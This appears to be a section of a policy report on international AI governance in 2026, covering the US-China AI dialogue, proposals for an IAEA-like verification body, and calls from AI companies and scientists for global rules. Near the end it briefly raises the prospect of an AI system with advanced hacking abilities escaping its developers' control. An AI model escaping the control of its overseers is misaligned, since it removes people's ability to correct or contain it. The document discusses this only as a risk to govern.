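The United States and China, the two most important governments for AI, have agreed to hold talks on it. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

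On 10 November, before a meeting in Shenzhen, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the eve of the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel between them or what would happen after an alert.

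The channel could still lead towards verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Such reporting rules would be the beginnings of a national declaration. But each government would be reporting on itself, and nobody would check what it left out. McGuire thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

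The United States is unlikely to sign soon. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead. The accord that six companies signed that month is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Democrats won control of Congress in November with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count, but they would need 290 and 67 to override a veto. They could pass rules on chip exports with Republican help, but only the president can ratify a protocol, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

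The American public is more cautious about AI than the president. In a poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of adults thought it was developing too fast. That might matter to the next president, but people who want slower development at home may not want foreign inspectors in American data centres.

The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call went furthest, asking UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

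Stubb also prefers an IAEA-like body within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. DCNews took this as a reference to Trump. Støre hopes that the G7 and the G20, smaller groups of large economies, will take up the idea. Of everything governments have proposed, the call's phrase about existing mechanisms is closest to the Additional Protocol's legal form, but the call is not binding and its backers have not said which mechanism they mean.

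### What the companies and scientists want

The largest AI laboratories now publicly ask for international rules. On 21 September OpenAI called for a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and asked for global standards (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, joined him in calling for international cooperation (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

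In October Altman described three possible futures to his staff, according to Huxiu. Governments could create a body like the IAEA, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get so far ahead that it could stop the others. He preferred the first and rejected the last. Under the first, developers would continue their research but have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model reached a certain level of ability. He hoped to settle on a direction within a year.

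That is close to what a protocol could provide, and Altman's support helps because companies that opposed an AI protocol could block the national laws it would need. But he also said that OpenAI must keep competing in the meantime, and he gave no sign of wanting the United States to accept inspectors before China does.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also planning a standards body for advanced AI, which they expect to launch around the end of 2026. They disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027. A common industry standard would give inspectors something to check against, which AI now lacks, but it could also give governments an excuse to leave the checking to the industry.

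By early August 2026, 1,376 of the companies' employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to work with others on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. The body's job would be much narrower than verifying training runs, and governments would probably accept it more readily, since even a government in an AI race gains little from a system that escapes its control.

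None of these governments, companies or scientists has publicly proposed an opt-in protocol to an existing body. Most want a new institution or have not specified a form.

The IAEA has not offered to take on this role. Rafael Grossi told RIA Novosti in July that algorithms were so complex that it was almost impossible to cover what was happening in Russia, China and the United States, and that nobody should pretend to manage it all together. He preferred to work directly with the leading companies to obtain some minimum guarantees, as the Agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. This would avoid waiting for reluctant governments, but it would give inspectors no legal right to enter any site. According to RIA Novosti, Russia asked the Agency's Secretariat in June to consider a technical working group on AI, but only on its use in nuclear power.
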